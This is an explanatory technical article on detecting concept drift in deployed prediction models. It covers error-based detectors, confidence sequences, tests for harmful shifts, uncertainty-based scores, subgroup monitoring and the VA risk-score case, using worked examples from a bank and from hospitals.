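Both kinds of guarantee can be built on a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals updated as data arrive. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true error rate at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing it at one time chosen in advance. An analyst can therefore check the sequence after every case and stop at any time.

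However, a confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. In an example by Shekhar and Ramdas with normally distributed data and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% sequence extends about 0.13 on either side of the average after 1,000 cases, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary interval.

Shekhar and Ramdas first describe a simple detector that builds one sequence of intervals from the start of the data and raises an alarm when a later interval does not overlap an earlier one. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α, a level the user chooses. However, its delay in detecting a change after a long stable period grows roughly with the square root of the period's length, as DDM's does.

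Their main method adds a second sequence that starts with the newest case and works backward. If nothing has changed, both sequences should contain the same error rate. After a change, the forward sequence still reflects mostly old cases, while the backward one can settle near the new rate. The detector raises an alarm when the two have no value in common. Its average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm, is at least 1/(2α), or 1,000 steps for an α of 0.0005. Like any method that has to estimate the old rate from the stream, it needs enough cases from before the change. For example, a change right after the first case looks the same in the data as no change.

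### Testing for harm instead of change

Even a detector that controls false alarms perfectly can raise alarms about changes that don't matter. If each half of ADWIN's window held a million cases, a difference of less than half a percentage point between the halves would trigger an alarm. The change would be real, but a bank would be unlikely to replace a model because of it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model has become worse by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. They call a shift *harmful* if it raises the model's average loss beyond that tolerance and *benign* otherwise. With the error rate as the loss, their method works as follows:

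1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from before deployment, and calculate an upper confidence bound U for the true rate.
2. After each new label, use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound L for the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the chance of error is at most δ/2 for each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. An alarm is false if the average error rate has not yet exceeded the old rate by more than the tolerance. The method assumes that cases are independent, but the new distribution can keep changing, so the guarantee also holds during slow drift. A user can also set an absolute limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

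*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to streams with few labels and gives a simple formula for the first bound. The formula adds √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) to the error rate measured on n cases. Suppose the bank's model was wrong on 10% of 5,000 test loans, and the bank chooses a δ of 0.05 and a tolerance of 5 points. This adds 1.9 points to the error rate, so with the tolerance included, the lower bound L has to exceed 16.9%. If the true error rate is 20% from the first day of deployment, a confidence sequence like the one in Shekhar and Ramdas's example, rescaled for errors, reaches that level after about 4,600 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which can detect harm much earlier.

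The method is much slower if the model works well at first, because L tracks the average since deployment. If the jump to 20% comes after 10,000 loans at the old rate, that average doesn't reach 16.9% until more than 22,000 loans later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. In a test that starts just after the change, earlier successes don't dilute the average. With so many tests, however, the user can no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and has to rely on the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm. A classic result shows that tests at level δ give an average run length of at least 1/δ. At a δ of 0.05 that guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so δ has to be much smaller.

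The tolerance makes the alarm more useful, but statistics can't determine how large it should be. A bank that sets it too high may ignore expensive errors, while one that sets it near zero is again testing for almost any increase.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Lu and colleagues choose thresholds by their effect on the model's accuracy rather than by how often they cause false alarms. They prove that detecting every drift immediately, without any false alarms, does not always give the best accuracy. A very small drift, for example, may trigger retraining that discards useful knowledge. They also prove that no fixed threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of retraining.

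A third theorem states that the best threshold that can change over time does at least as well as the best fixed one. This is almost true by definition, since a threshold that can change can also stay constant. The theorem doesn't show that an algorithm can find the best values while the data are still arriving.

Their algorithm looks for good values by testing each alarm. Data arrive in batches, and when a detector signals drift, the algorithm runs three models side by side on the next few batches:

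- One model adapts to the batch before the alarm. If it does best, the alarm came too late, and the algorithm makes the detector more sensitive.
- One adapts to the batch that caused the alarm. If it does best, the threshold stays the same.
- One is the old model without any adaptation. If it does best, the alarm was probably false, and the algorithm makes the detector less sensitive.

The winner then becomes the main model. In one test on airline delays, a version of HDDM that gives recent cases more weight raised 36 alarms, and the model's accuracy was 48.6%. With the adjustable threshold, it raised three alarms and accuracy was 58.3%. With a neural network and KSWIN, the method raised accuracy on an artificial dataset from 78% to 94%.

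Most of the other combinations of dataset, detector and model also improved, usually by less, but some got worse. On the airline data, accuracy with the unweighted version of HDDM fell from 55.6% to 52.2% when a simple classifier learned only after alarms. Lu and colleagues attribute such failures to the short comparison, in which one model can do better by chance. A few batches may not contain enough cases to distinguish models whose error rates differ by two points.

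With the adjustable threshold, users also lose the known frequency of false alarms that Ross and colleagues wanted from their moving-average chart. That may be acceptable when an alarm only triggers automatic retraining, but less so when an analyst has to decide whether to investigate it.

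## When the error rate and the concept change separately

A model's error rate can rise without any change in P(Y|X) if harder cases become more common. P(Y|X) can also change while the error rate stays steady, because the effects of changes in different groups can offset each other. Even so, people who use an error-based detector to find real drift usually take a rise in the error rate to mean that P(Y|X) has changed and a steady rate to mean that it hasn't.

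### Changes that cancel out

The earlier model erred on 5% of easy cases, which were 80% of the total, and on 30% of hard ones, for an overall error rate of 10%. If its error rate rises to 8% on easy cases and falls to 18% on hard ones, the overall rate is still 10% (6.4% + 3.6%). For the bank, this could happen in a year when large employers lay off staff while small businesses recover. P(Y|X) has changed in both groups, but the overall error rate has not, so DDM, CUSUM and ADWIN have no change to detect, however many cases they get.

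Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near cancellation can delay an alarm for years. If the error rate on hard cases falls only to 20%, the overall rate rises to 10.4%. The earlier formula for comparing two windows gives about 71,000 labelled cases per window to detect that rise. At 1,000 loans a month, the bank would need about six years to fill each window.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* that real drift can leave the error rate unchanged. They hold P(X) fixed and separate the inputs whose correct label has changed from the rest. The model's errors on the rest stay the same, so the error rate can change only through the inputs with new labels. If the average change in loss on those inputs is zero, the error rate stays the same.

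With two possible outcomes and no noise, every changed label turns a right prediction into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one. The error rate stays the same only if the model was previously wrong on exactly half of the cases whose labels changed. Such a drift can therefore affect at most twice as many cases as the model was getting wrong. A model with an error rate of 10% could keep that rate after a drift that changes the labels of 20% of cases, but any drift that changes labels raises the error rate of a perfect model.

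The error rate can stay the same when the true boundary moves. Suppose a model predicts "positive" when x₀ + x₁ > 0, but the true boundary is x₀ + x₁ = −0.5. The model is wrong about the 14% of cases where the sum is between −0.5 and 0. If the true boundary moves to 0.5, the model is right about those cases but wrong about the 14% between 0 and 0.5. The correct label has changed for 28% of cases, but the error rate is still 14%. All the errors were missed positives before the change and are false positives after it, so tracking the two kinds of error separately would reveal the drift.

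The error rate can also stay the same because the task gets easier while the model gets out of date. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10%, the lowest any model could achieve. Later this irreducible error falls to 4%, but the old model's error rate is still 10%, now 6 points worse than the best possible model's. Retraining could therefore remove more than half of the errors, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

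In their 2022 paper on decision boundaries, Hinder and colleagues work out when the error rate reliably indicates whether a model that started as the best in its class still is. If the lowest achievable loss has not risen, a rise in the model's loss means a better model now exists. If the lowest achievable loss has not fallen, a model that is no longer the best must show a rise in loss. Both conclusions hold together only if the lowest achievable loss stays constant, and the error stream contains no information about whether it has.

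### A finer score than right or wrong

Lu and colleagues propose monitoring the *prediction uncertainty index*, or PU-index, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Suppose the bank's model gives one borrower a 95% chance of repaying and another a 60% chance, and both repay. Both predictions are right, so each adds a 0 to the error stream, but the PU-index is 0.05 for the first and 0.40 for the second. If the probabilities the model gives to repayers fall from around 95% towards 60%, the index rises before any prediction becomes wrong.

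The index can detect a change that the error rate misses, but calculating it requires the true outcome, so the bank would have to wait as long for the index as for the error rate.

Lu and colleagues built a detector called PUDD on the index. It sorts the scores into bins. One bin holds all the wrong predictions, and a clustering algorithm divides the right ones among several others. For every possible split of the recent data into an older and a newer part, PUDD uses a chi-square test to check whether the share of scores in each bin differs between the two parts.

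Two windows with the same share of cases in every bin must have the same error rate, because one bin contains all the errors. However, windows with the same error rate can have different shares in the other bins. In an example by Lu and colleagues, half of the predictions are wrong in each of two windows. In the first window, all the scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the second, the model is less confident, and all the scores are between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9.

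Lu and colleagues conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate, which is true when the exact share of cases in each bin is known. A test on a limited number of cases must also allow for chance variation in every bin. If there are five bins for correct predictions and only the error rate changes, the test needs about 60% more cases than a test of the error rate alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

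Some drifts change neither the index nor the error rate. In the example where the boundary moves from −0.5 to 0.5, suppose the model's confidence depends only on how far x₀ + x₁ is from 0. The situation after the move mirrors the one before, so the scores have the same distribution. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* notes more generally that signals based on a model's uncertainty depend on the model and may not fully capture changes in the process that generates the data.

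Lu and colleagues compared PUDD with seven classic detectors, using three types of classifier on eight data streams. When the classifiers kept learning between alarms, PUDD had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations. When they learned only at the start and after alarms, it did so in 15. The comparison included PUDD at three thresholds, which gave it three chances to rank first.

Many of the differences in accuracy were small. On the electricity records, a neural network that kept learning was right 74.9% of the time with PUDD and 72.3% with Page-Hinkley, the best of the other detectors. A naive Bayes classifier that learned only after alarms was right at most 63% of the time with PUDD, compared with 70% with Page-Hinkley.

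These figures are accuracies after retraining, so they do not show that PUDD detects drift earlier. As Gower-Winter and colleagues argue, retraining can improve accuracy even after a false alarm. They also note that detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better, up to a point. PUDD came first most often at its strictest threshold, where it raises the fewest alarms. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of high sensitivity, but it could equally mean that many alarms at the looser thresholds did not help.

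### Real drift and model drift

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, examine whether any detector based on a model's loss can reliably find real drift. By their definition, real drift occurs when the outcome Y depends on time, given the input X. For the bank, this means the year of an application helps predict default even among applications with identical forms. The definition applies only to inputs that occur in more than one period, because otherwise there is nothing to compare.

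The paper then defines *model drift*, which is a change that matters to a particular class of models. It exists if using the best model for each period gives a lower average loss than the best single model for all periods. For example, if the boundary moves from 0 to 1 halfway through a stream, two models, one for each period, can be right every time. Any single model has an average error rate of at least 13%, so there is model drift.

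Hinder and colleagues prove that model drift and real drift always occur together if the class of models is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function and the loss is the squared error of the model's numerical output, such as a predicted probability. If the loss is the error rate instead, real drift can occur without model drift. For example, when the default rate of the self-employed rises from 20% to 35%, the best predicted probability changes, so there is model drift under squared error. But the best yes-or-no prediction is still that they will repay, so there is no model drift under the error rate.

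For less flexible classes, the paper has a "no free lunch" theorem. It uses the *VC dimension* of a class, which is the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that predict default for everyone whose debt is above some cutoff has VC dimension 1. These rules can give a single borrower either label, but none of them can predict default for only the less indebted of two borrowers.

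For any class with a finite VC dimension, some real drift causes no model drift. This can be proved by counting. Nine borrowers can default or repay in 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A cutoff can divide them in only ten ways and make from 0 to 9 errors, so there are at most 100 pairs of a best cutoff and an error count. Some of the 512 combinations must therefore share a pair. If the outcomes change from one combination to another with the same pair, P(Y|X) changes, but the best cutoff and its error rate do not.

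Suppose the four borrowers with the most debt default, and so does one with very little. The best debt cutoff separates the top four from the rest and misclassifies one borrower. If a different borrower with very little debt defaults instead of that one, the same cutoff is still the best and still misclassifies one.

The theorem also shows that model drift can occur without real drift. The proof uses two groups of inputs, chosen so that models in the class can label either group correctly but no single model can label both correctly. If the first half of the stream comes from one group and the second half from the other, the best model changes although P(Y|X) does not. This is why the error rate of the linear model in an earlier example went from 0 to 100% when the sign of one input changed.

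Hinder and colleagues describe four possible explanations for what a loss-based detector finds:

| | The models can fit the task | The models are too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Loss unchanged | No real drift | Real drift that the models smooth over |
| Loss changed | Real drift | No single model fits all the inputs, so a new mix of inputs changes the loss |

The table omits changes in the mix of cases. A harder or easier mix can change the loss without real drift or any fault in the model.

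The theorem rules out a loss-based detector that works for every possible drift, but it does not show how often such detectors fail on real data. Hinder and colleagues recommend models that are flexible enough for the distributions the user expects but simple enough to learn quickly. They also point out that detecting a change of any kind in the joint distribution is easier, and that general methods exist for this if there is enough data. A user could apply one of these methods to find when the data changed, then test whether P(Y|X) changed at that point.

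### Detection experiments

Hinder and colleagues ran two experiments to see how well error-based detectors find real drift. They prepared the data as in their 2022 study of accuracy under virtual drift, and created real drift by switching labels.

One experiment used eight types of model, each trained on 200 cases and not updated afterwards. Each test stream had 200 cases from the training distribution, followed by 200 that contained real drift, virtual drift, both or neither. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 125 cases of the change. Of the six detectors, only ADWIN, EDDM and KSWIN raised alarms, and a very large share of those from ADWIN and EDDM were false. Virtual drift alone was the hardest to detect, and real and virtual drift together were the easiest.

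The other experiment used models that kept learning and started over after an alarm. Each stream had six blocks of 250 cases. Real drift occurred only at the start of the fourth block, together with virtual drift. Most of the other blocks began with virtual drift alone. Hinder and colleagues split each block in half and counted an alarm as correct only in the first half of the fourth block.

They scored each set-up by its F1, which here combines *recall*, the share of real drifts that the detector found in time, with *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct:

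F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector of real drift scores 1. A detector that raises an alarm in all twelve half-blocks has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15. The table gives averages over 200 runs for some of the set-ups. Its last row is for ShapeDD, a detector that compares the data instead of the errors.

| Model and detector | F1, electricity | F1, SEA | F1, STAGGER | Alarms in the 7 half-blocks without drift, electricity |
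|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in an ensemble, DDM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 5.4 |
| Decision trees in an ensemble, HDDM | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Decision rules in an ensemble, KSWIN | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| Decision rules alone, KSWIN | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| ShapeDD | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

On the electricity data, nearest neighbours with DDM did barely better than raising an alarm in every half-block would have. It found the real drift in 96% of runs, mostly because it raised alarms almost everywhere. The decision rules with KSWIN did well on the same data but found almost nothing on SEA, so success on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another. ShapeDD rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. Its F1 is low because it also responds to virtual drift, and a detector that found every change, real or virtual, would score only 0.33.

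Blocks of 250 cases are very short for these methods. By the earlier calculation, DDM needs 239 cases after 1,000 stable ones to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, so its alarm would have come too late to count as correct. The models also needed about 200 cases to reach their usual accuracy after starting over. The results are therefore good evidence about short streams that change often, but weak evidence about a loan model with years of stable data.

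Oda used longer streams, with 10,000 cases before the change and 10,000 after it. Oda tuned the error-based detectors to avoid false alarms on stable data where possible, but they still raised alarms on streams where only P(X) changed. With real drift, retraining the model on 2,000 new labels after each alarm raised accuracy from 87% to 92% on SEA and from 60% to 86% on STAGGER. With virtual drift, retraining raised it only from 89.4% to 89.6%, though the gain would be larger for a model too simple to fit the old and new inputs together.

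Oda's own method trains two classifiers to tell old cases from recent ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the outcomes. If the second does better, P(Y|X) has changed, which is how Hinder and colleagues define real drift. The method made no mistakes in 40 runs, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. Those runs covered only four kinds of stream, so the result does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. When old and new inputs barely overlap, the method labels the two periods not comparable.

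### Whether harmless drift matters

If the bank only wants accurate predictions, it may not need to know about drift that doesn't reduce accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas defend this view and give an example of a large but harmless change. Two classes form clusters whose centers are four standard deviations apart, and the share of positives falls from 70% to 30%. A model with its boundary midway between the clusters misclassifies about 2.3% of cases both before and after the change, so an alarm would only create unnecessary work.

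*Failing Loudly* (2018) likewise observes that distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. It suggests a way to check for harm with few labels. The user trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, gets labels for the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and measures the prediction model's accuracy on them. Low accuracy on these inputs is a reason to worry, but it does not estimate the overall error rate because they are the inputs least typical of the old data.

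Some shifts raise accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that had learned to predict income from men's records in 1994 US census data was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on men. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than a margin for sampling error, which is wide when there are few test cases. With 500 cases, a 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about 6 points. A harmful shift can therefore count as benign if there are too few test cases to show the harm.

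An unchanged error rate is a good reason to ignore a drift if all errors are equally harmful and no better model has become possible, but neither condition is safe to assume. A bank usually loses more by lending to a defaulter than by rejecting someone who would have repaid, so its losses would change if one kind of error replaced the other. And if the irreducible error has fallen, an old model with an unchanged error rate may make many more errors than a new one would. A drift that has been harmless so far may also be the start of a harmful one, which is why Lu and colleagues want to detect it before the error rate changes.

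The argument does not apply when the goal is to find drift itself. In network security, for example, a change in the data may indicate an attack, whether or not it makes a model less accurate. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* distinguishes keeping a model accurate from monitoring a system for unexpected behavior, and describes loss-based detection as typically unsuitable for monitoring.

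Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, tested this on a simulated water network modelled on part of Limassol in Cyprus. The network had 29 pressure sensors, read every 15 minutes, and the simulated leaks were 7 to 19 mm wide. The researchers trained models on two weeks of data without leaks, some to predict the next reading and others to predict one sensor's reading from those of the other sensors. If a leak makes the predictions worse, the leak should be detectable from the size of the errors.

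Small leaks hardly increased the prediction errors, and using the errors to detect them worked little better than chance. Models that predicted one sensor's readings from the others gave reasonable results only for leaks of about 15 mm or more. Vaquet and colleagues explain that the models generalized too well, since they stayed accurate when a small leak changed the pressures. This helps a water company that wants reliable predictions, but it makes small leaks hard to detect from the errors.

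Comparing the pressure readings directly worked much better. The best method trained a classifier to tell one week of readings from the next, and with a linear classifier it could detect even 7 mm leaks after about five days. One-day windows made weekends look like drift, and with windows of two weeks or more, seasonal changes outweighed the leak. This approach had some advantage in the comparison because it used a week of readings at a time, or 672 per sensor, while the loss-based test judged each prediction error separately. Averaging the errors over a week might have revealed smaller leaks.

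## What a single accuracy figure hides

A model's errors can change in type, or move from one group of people to another, while their total stays the same. This happened with Care Assessment Needs, a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses for more than five million patients. It estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for patients in VA primary care each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked their outcomes the following March. The data contain 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people.

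The VA had fitted the model, a logistic regression, to 2016 records, and the researchers kept its coefficients fixed. They counted patients as flagged if their scores were in the top tenth, a cutoff that several VA offices use.

| Share of all patients | December 2016 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome (true positives) | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, did not have it (false positives) | 8.17% | 8.57% |
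| Not flagged, had the outcome (false negatives) | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, did not have it (true negatives) | 88.05% | 88.45% |

Accuracy, the share of true positives plus the share of true negatives, was 89.87% in both 2016 (1.82% + 88.05%) and 2020 (1.42% + 88.45%). Over the same period, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate added 18,288 false positives.

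### Why the accuracy stayed the same

The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.76% to 2.97% of patients, but the score still flagged a tenth of them. If f is the share of patients flagged, π the share with the outcome and TP the share of true positives, then

accuracy = 1 − f − π + 2 · TP

The fall in π raised accuracy by 0.79 points, but a 0.40-point fall in true positives lowered it by 0.80 points, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

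They cancelled because the score caught 48% of events in both years, so it lost about one true positive for every two events that disappeared. If it had caught 80% of events, the same fall in π would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

A rule that always predicted "no event" would have been right for about 96% of patients in 2016 and 97% in 2020. A perfect ranking would have been less accurate, at 93.8% and 93.0%, because the program flags a tenth of patients when only 3% or 4% have the outcome, so many flags must be false positives. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a program that deliberately flags more people than will need help.

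Nearly all of the fall from 18.3% to 14.3% in the share of flagged patients who had the outcome came from the outcome becoming rarer. Even with a perfect ranking, that share would have fallen from about 38% to 30%, and Kolla and colleagues found that the AUC was stable. The score still ranked patients about as well, but a larger share of the attention given to flagged patients went to people who would not have had the outcome.

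The VA also tracks the share of flagged patients who receive a palliative care visit. This share hardly changed, from 2.9% for 2018 scores to 2.8% for 2020 scores. But among the flagged patients who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly supports this. The largest fall in the outcome, from 3.89% to 3.13%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day period for the later scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only its last weeks.

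### What each measure reveals

Four other measures help to show what has changed:

- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of actual positives that the model flags. It equals one minus the miss rate.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the model flags.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are positive.
- *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome.

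A pure base-rate shift leaves sensitivity and the false positive rate unchanged. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), which virtual drift leaves unchanged. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model perfectly calibrated for every input stays so under virtual drift. The table assumes such a model and a fixed threshold.

| Measure | Base-rate shift with fixed profiles | Virtual drift alone | Other real drift |
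|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, false positive rate | No change | Can change | Can change |
| Precision | Rises or falls with the base rate | Can change | Can change |
| Calibration | Gets worse | No change | Usually gets worse |

Precision and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The bank's better model, which catches 60% of defaulters and flags 5% of repayers, becomes less accurate as defaults rise from 8% to 20% of loans. Its precision rises from 51% to 75%, because a larger share of the applicants it flags are defaulters.

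The VA score's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate of death or hospitalization fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If only the mix of patients had changed, a well-calibrated model's average prediction would have fallen along with the actual rate. P(Y|X) therefore probably changed as well, meaning that patients with similar records became less likely to die or be hospitalized.

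A further test by Kolla and colleagues supports this explanation. They found large shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, including office visits and laboratory results, and name such inputs as contributors to the drift. But removing the inputs they suspected and refitting the model on 2016 data did not reduce the drift.

Van Amsterdam expects a new mix of patients to change a prognostic model's AUC but not its calibration, because patients' characteristics help cause the outcome. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a change in how common it is should affect calibration but not the AUC. In a review of heart-disease models, the variance in AUC between studies was, as predicted, higher for prognostic models, by a factor of about eight. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no data to test the predictions about calibration.

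### Linear Four Rates

In *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, Wang and Abraham (2015) proposed a detector called Linear Four Rates. It simultaneously tracks sensitivity, precision, the share of actual negatives that the model leaves unflagged, and the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative.

Each new outcome updates two of the four rates. For example, when the bank's model fails to flag a defaulter, sensitivity and the share of unflagged applicants who repay both fall. The detector tracks each rate with a moving average like the one in Ross and colleagues' chart, but gives the latest relevant case a weight of 10%.

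The detector simulates many streams of independent predictions with the same long-run rate to estimate how far an average can move by chance. It gives a warning when any of the four averages leaves the range expected by chance, and declares drift when one crosses a stricter limit. Like DDM, it then retrains the model on the cases stored since the warning.

In one of Wang and Abraham's simulations, a fifth of cases were positive. The simulated change reduced sensitivity from 75% to 25%, but it also reduced the false positive rate from 19% to 6%, so the error rate stayed at 20%. Linear Four Rates detected the change within 200 cases in 91 of 100 runs, and DDM in none. Precision stayed at 50%, so monitoring precision alone would have missed the change too.

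Smaller changes were much harder to detect. When sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and the false positive rate from 30% to 20%, the detector found the change in only 16 of 100 runs. Wang and Abraham chose settings that showed their method at its best, so the comparison with other detectors somewhat favors it.

With these settings, the detector would probably have missed the VA score's loss of precision. The moving average depends mostly on the latest ten or twenty flagged patients, and at a precision of 18% its standard deviation is about 9 points. A fall of 4 points would be too small to distinguish from random variation, although it is unmistakable when comparing two years with half a million flagged patients each. Wang and Abraham found that plain averages react more slowly but are better at detecting small changes in the long run.

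Software may also describe the four rates differently. Menelaus' *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, the documentation for an open-source version, lists sensitivity, the miss rate, the false positive rate and its complement. Only two of these are independent, because sensitivity and the miss rate add up to one, as do the other two. The list also omits precision.

### Averages over many diseases

Averaging over several prediction tasks can hide a change, just as adding up different kinds of error can. If a model detects 14 diseases and its AUC falls by 0.14 for only one of them, the average AUC falls by 0.01.

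In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. They used a model to check for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, the AUC averaged over the findings stayed about the same, even though radiologists could plainly see that the images had changed.

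A test that did not use the true labels did detect the change, though with a delay. The researchers represented each image by 512 numbers from a neural network and the model's 14 outputs. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from another and calculated how likely such a large difference would be by chance.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by increasing the share of X-rays from one hospital site. The averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for some individual diseases changed more. But these individual scores were very noisy, so a large change in one did not always mean drift.

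The average may have stayed flat because the model went on recognizing the 14 findings correctly, in which case the drift was harmless for that task. The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote those reports. Kore and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking the model when an alarm signals a change in the data.

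An accuracy check needs an up-to-date sample. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital audits it every month on 90 men and 10 women. The audit measures 89% accuracy. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the model's true accuracy falls to 81%, but an audit that still uses 90 men and 10 women will continue to measure 89%.

### Subgroups and the cost of monitoring them

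Average accuracy across all patients can hide large losses in particular groups. When Singh and colleagues moved their readmission model to a second hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients there. If that subgroup was equally common at both hospitals, accuracy did not fall for the other patients as a group.

Knowing which group is affected can also improve the repair. Retraining the insurance model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.730 but made predictions worse for some people. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic inputs, raised the AUC to 0.748. The difference between the two repairs is within the margin of error, but the targeted one didn't change predictions for anyone outside the subgroup.

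Dividing the data, however, leaves fewer cases for each measurement. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used 217,672 mammograms, including 7,346 positives. The two smallest racial groups had 19 and 14 positives. Since sensitivity depends only on positives, an overall sensitivity of 68% has a margin of error of about 1 point, but the same sensitivity in a group with 19 positives has a margin of about 21 points. The true margins are wider because many of the images come from the same patients.

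The bank would have this problem too. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, it would need about 300 defaulters in each window, by the earlier formula for comparing two windows. With 1,000 loans a month and a default rate of 8%, each window would take almost four months. If the bank divided its borrowers into ten equal groups and checked each separately, each window would take more than three years.

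Small samples can also cause false alarms if the threshold doesn't allow for them. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation of 30 days of monitoring without any drift. The population stability index, a common measure of change in a model's inputs, raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two days when there were 200. The usual threshold is 0.2 regardless of sample size, but with ten equally full bins and 50 cases, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

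Tracking more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm, on top of the increase from repeated testing over time. If the bank tracks four rates in each of ten groups, it has 40 series to monitor. If each series has a 5% chance of a false alarm during the year and the series are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Stricter limits reduce the number of false alarms, but they make real changes in small groups even harder to detect.

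Choosing the right threshold is also difficult. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM chart to monitor differences in error rates between simulated patient groups. At the reference threshold, the chart raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 real changes. Both kinds of mistake varied much more with the set of simulated patients than with the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set could fail on another.

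A monitoring team can limit the number of alarms by choosing a few measures that suit the decision the model supports. Kolla and colleagues suggest precision and the false positive rate where unnecessary interventions are the main concern, and sensitivity where the score determines who gets palliative care. Singh and colleagues also set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss that counts as important. These limits prevent alarms about trivial changes, but the minimum subgroup size means that the smallest groups are not monitored separately.

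## Monitoring a model that is being updated

Error-based detectors can detect a change only if the model's error rate stays elevated for a while afterward. A model that keeps learning sometimes corrects itself before enough errors have accumulated to trigger an alarm. Updates can also introduce errors that look like drift in the error stream.

### How learning erases the errors

Minato and colleagues studied this problem in an adaptive random forest of ten decision trees. Each tree updates its leaves, the end points that hold its predictions, with every new case. Each tree also has its own ADWIN detector, which compares the tree's recent errors with older ones. When ADWIN gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background, and when ADWIN confirms the change, the new tree replaces the old one. A separate CUSUM monitor outside the forest tracks the forest's combined errors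 to alert the people who run the model.

After a sudden change, three things happen:

1. The error rate jumps by Δe. The CUSUM score, which adds up errors beyond the normal rate, begins to rise by Δe − δ per case on average, where δ is the monitor's tolerance.
2. The trees learn the new rule, and after W cases the error rate is back to normal.
3. The score stops rising and starts to lose δ per case on average.

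The burst of errors therefore adds about (Δe − δ) · W to the score. If that is well below the threshold λ, the monitor will probably miss the change. The exact condition also allows for luck, because a chance run of errors can push the score higher than its average. Minato and colleagues prove that the monitor misses the burst with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

λ ≥ s₀ + (Δe − δ) · W + √( (W/2) · ln(W/ε) )

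Here s₀ is the score just before the change, and the last term is the allowance for random variation. Suppose a burst of errors raises the error rate by 0.50 for 30 cases, δ is 0.01 and the score starts at zero. The burst adds 14.7 to the score on average, and the allowance for ε = 0.05 is 9.8, for a total of 24.5. A monitor with a threshold of 25 will therefore miss at least 95% of such bursts. If the model did not learn, the higher error rate would persist and the score would reach 25 after about 51 cases.

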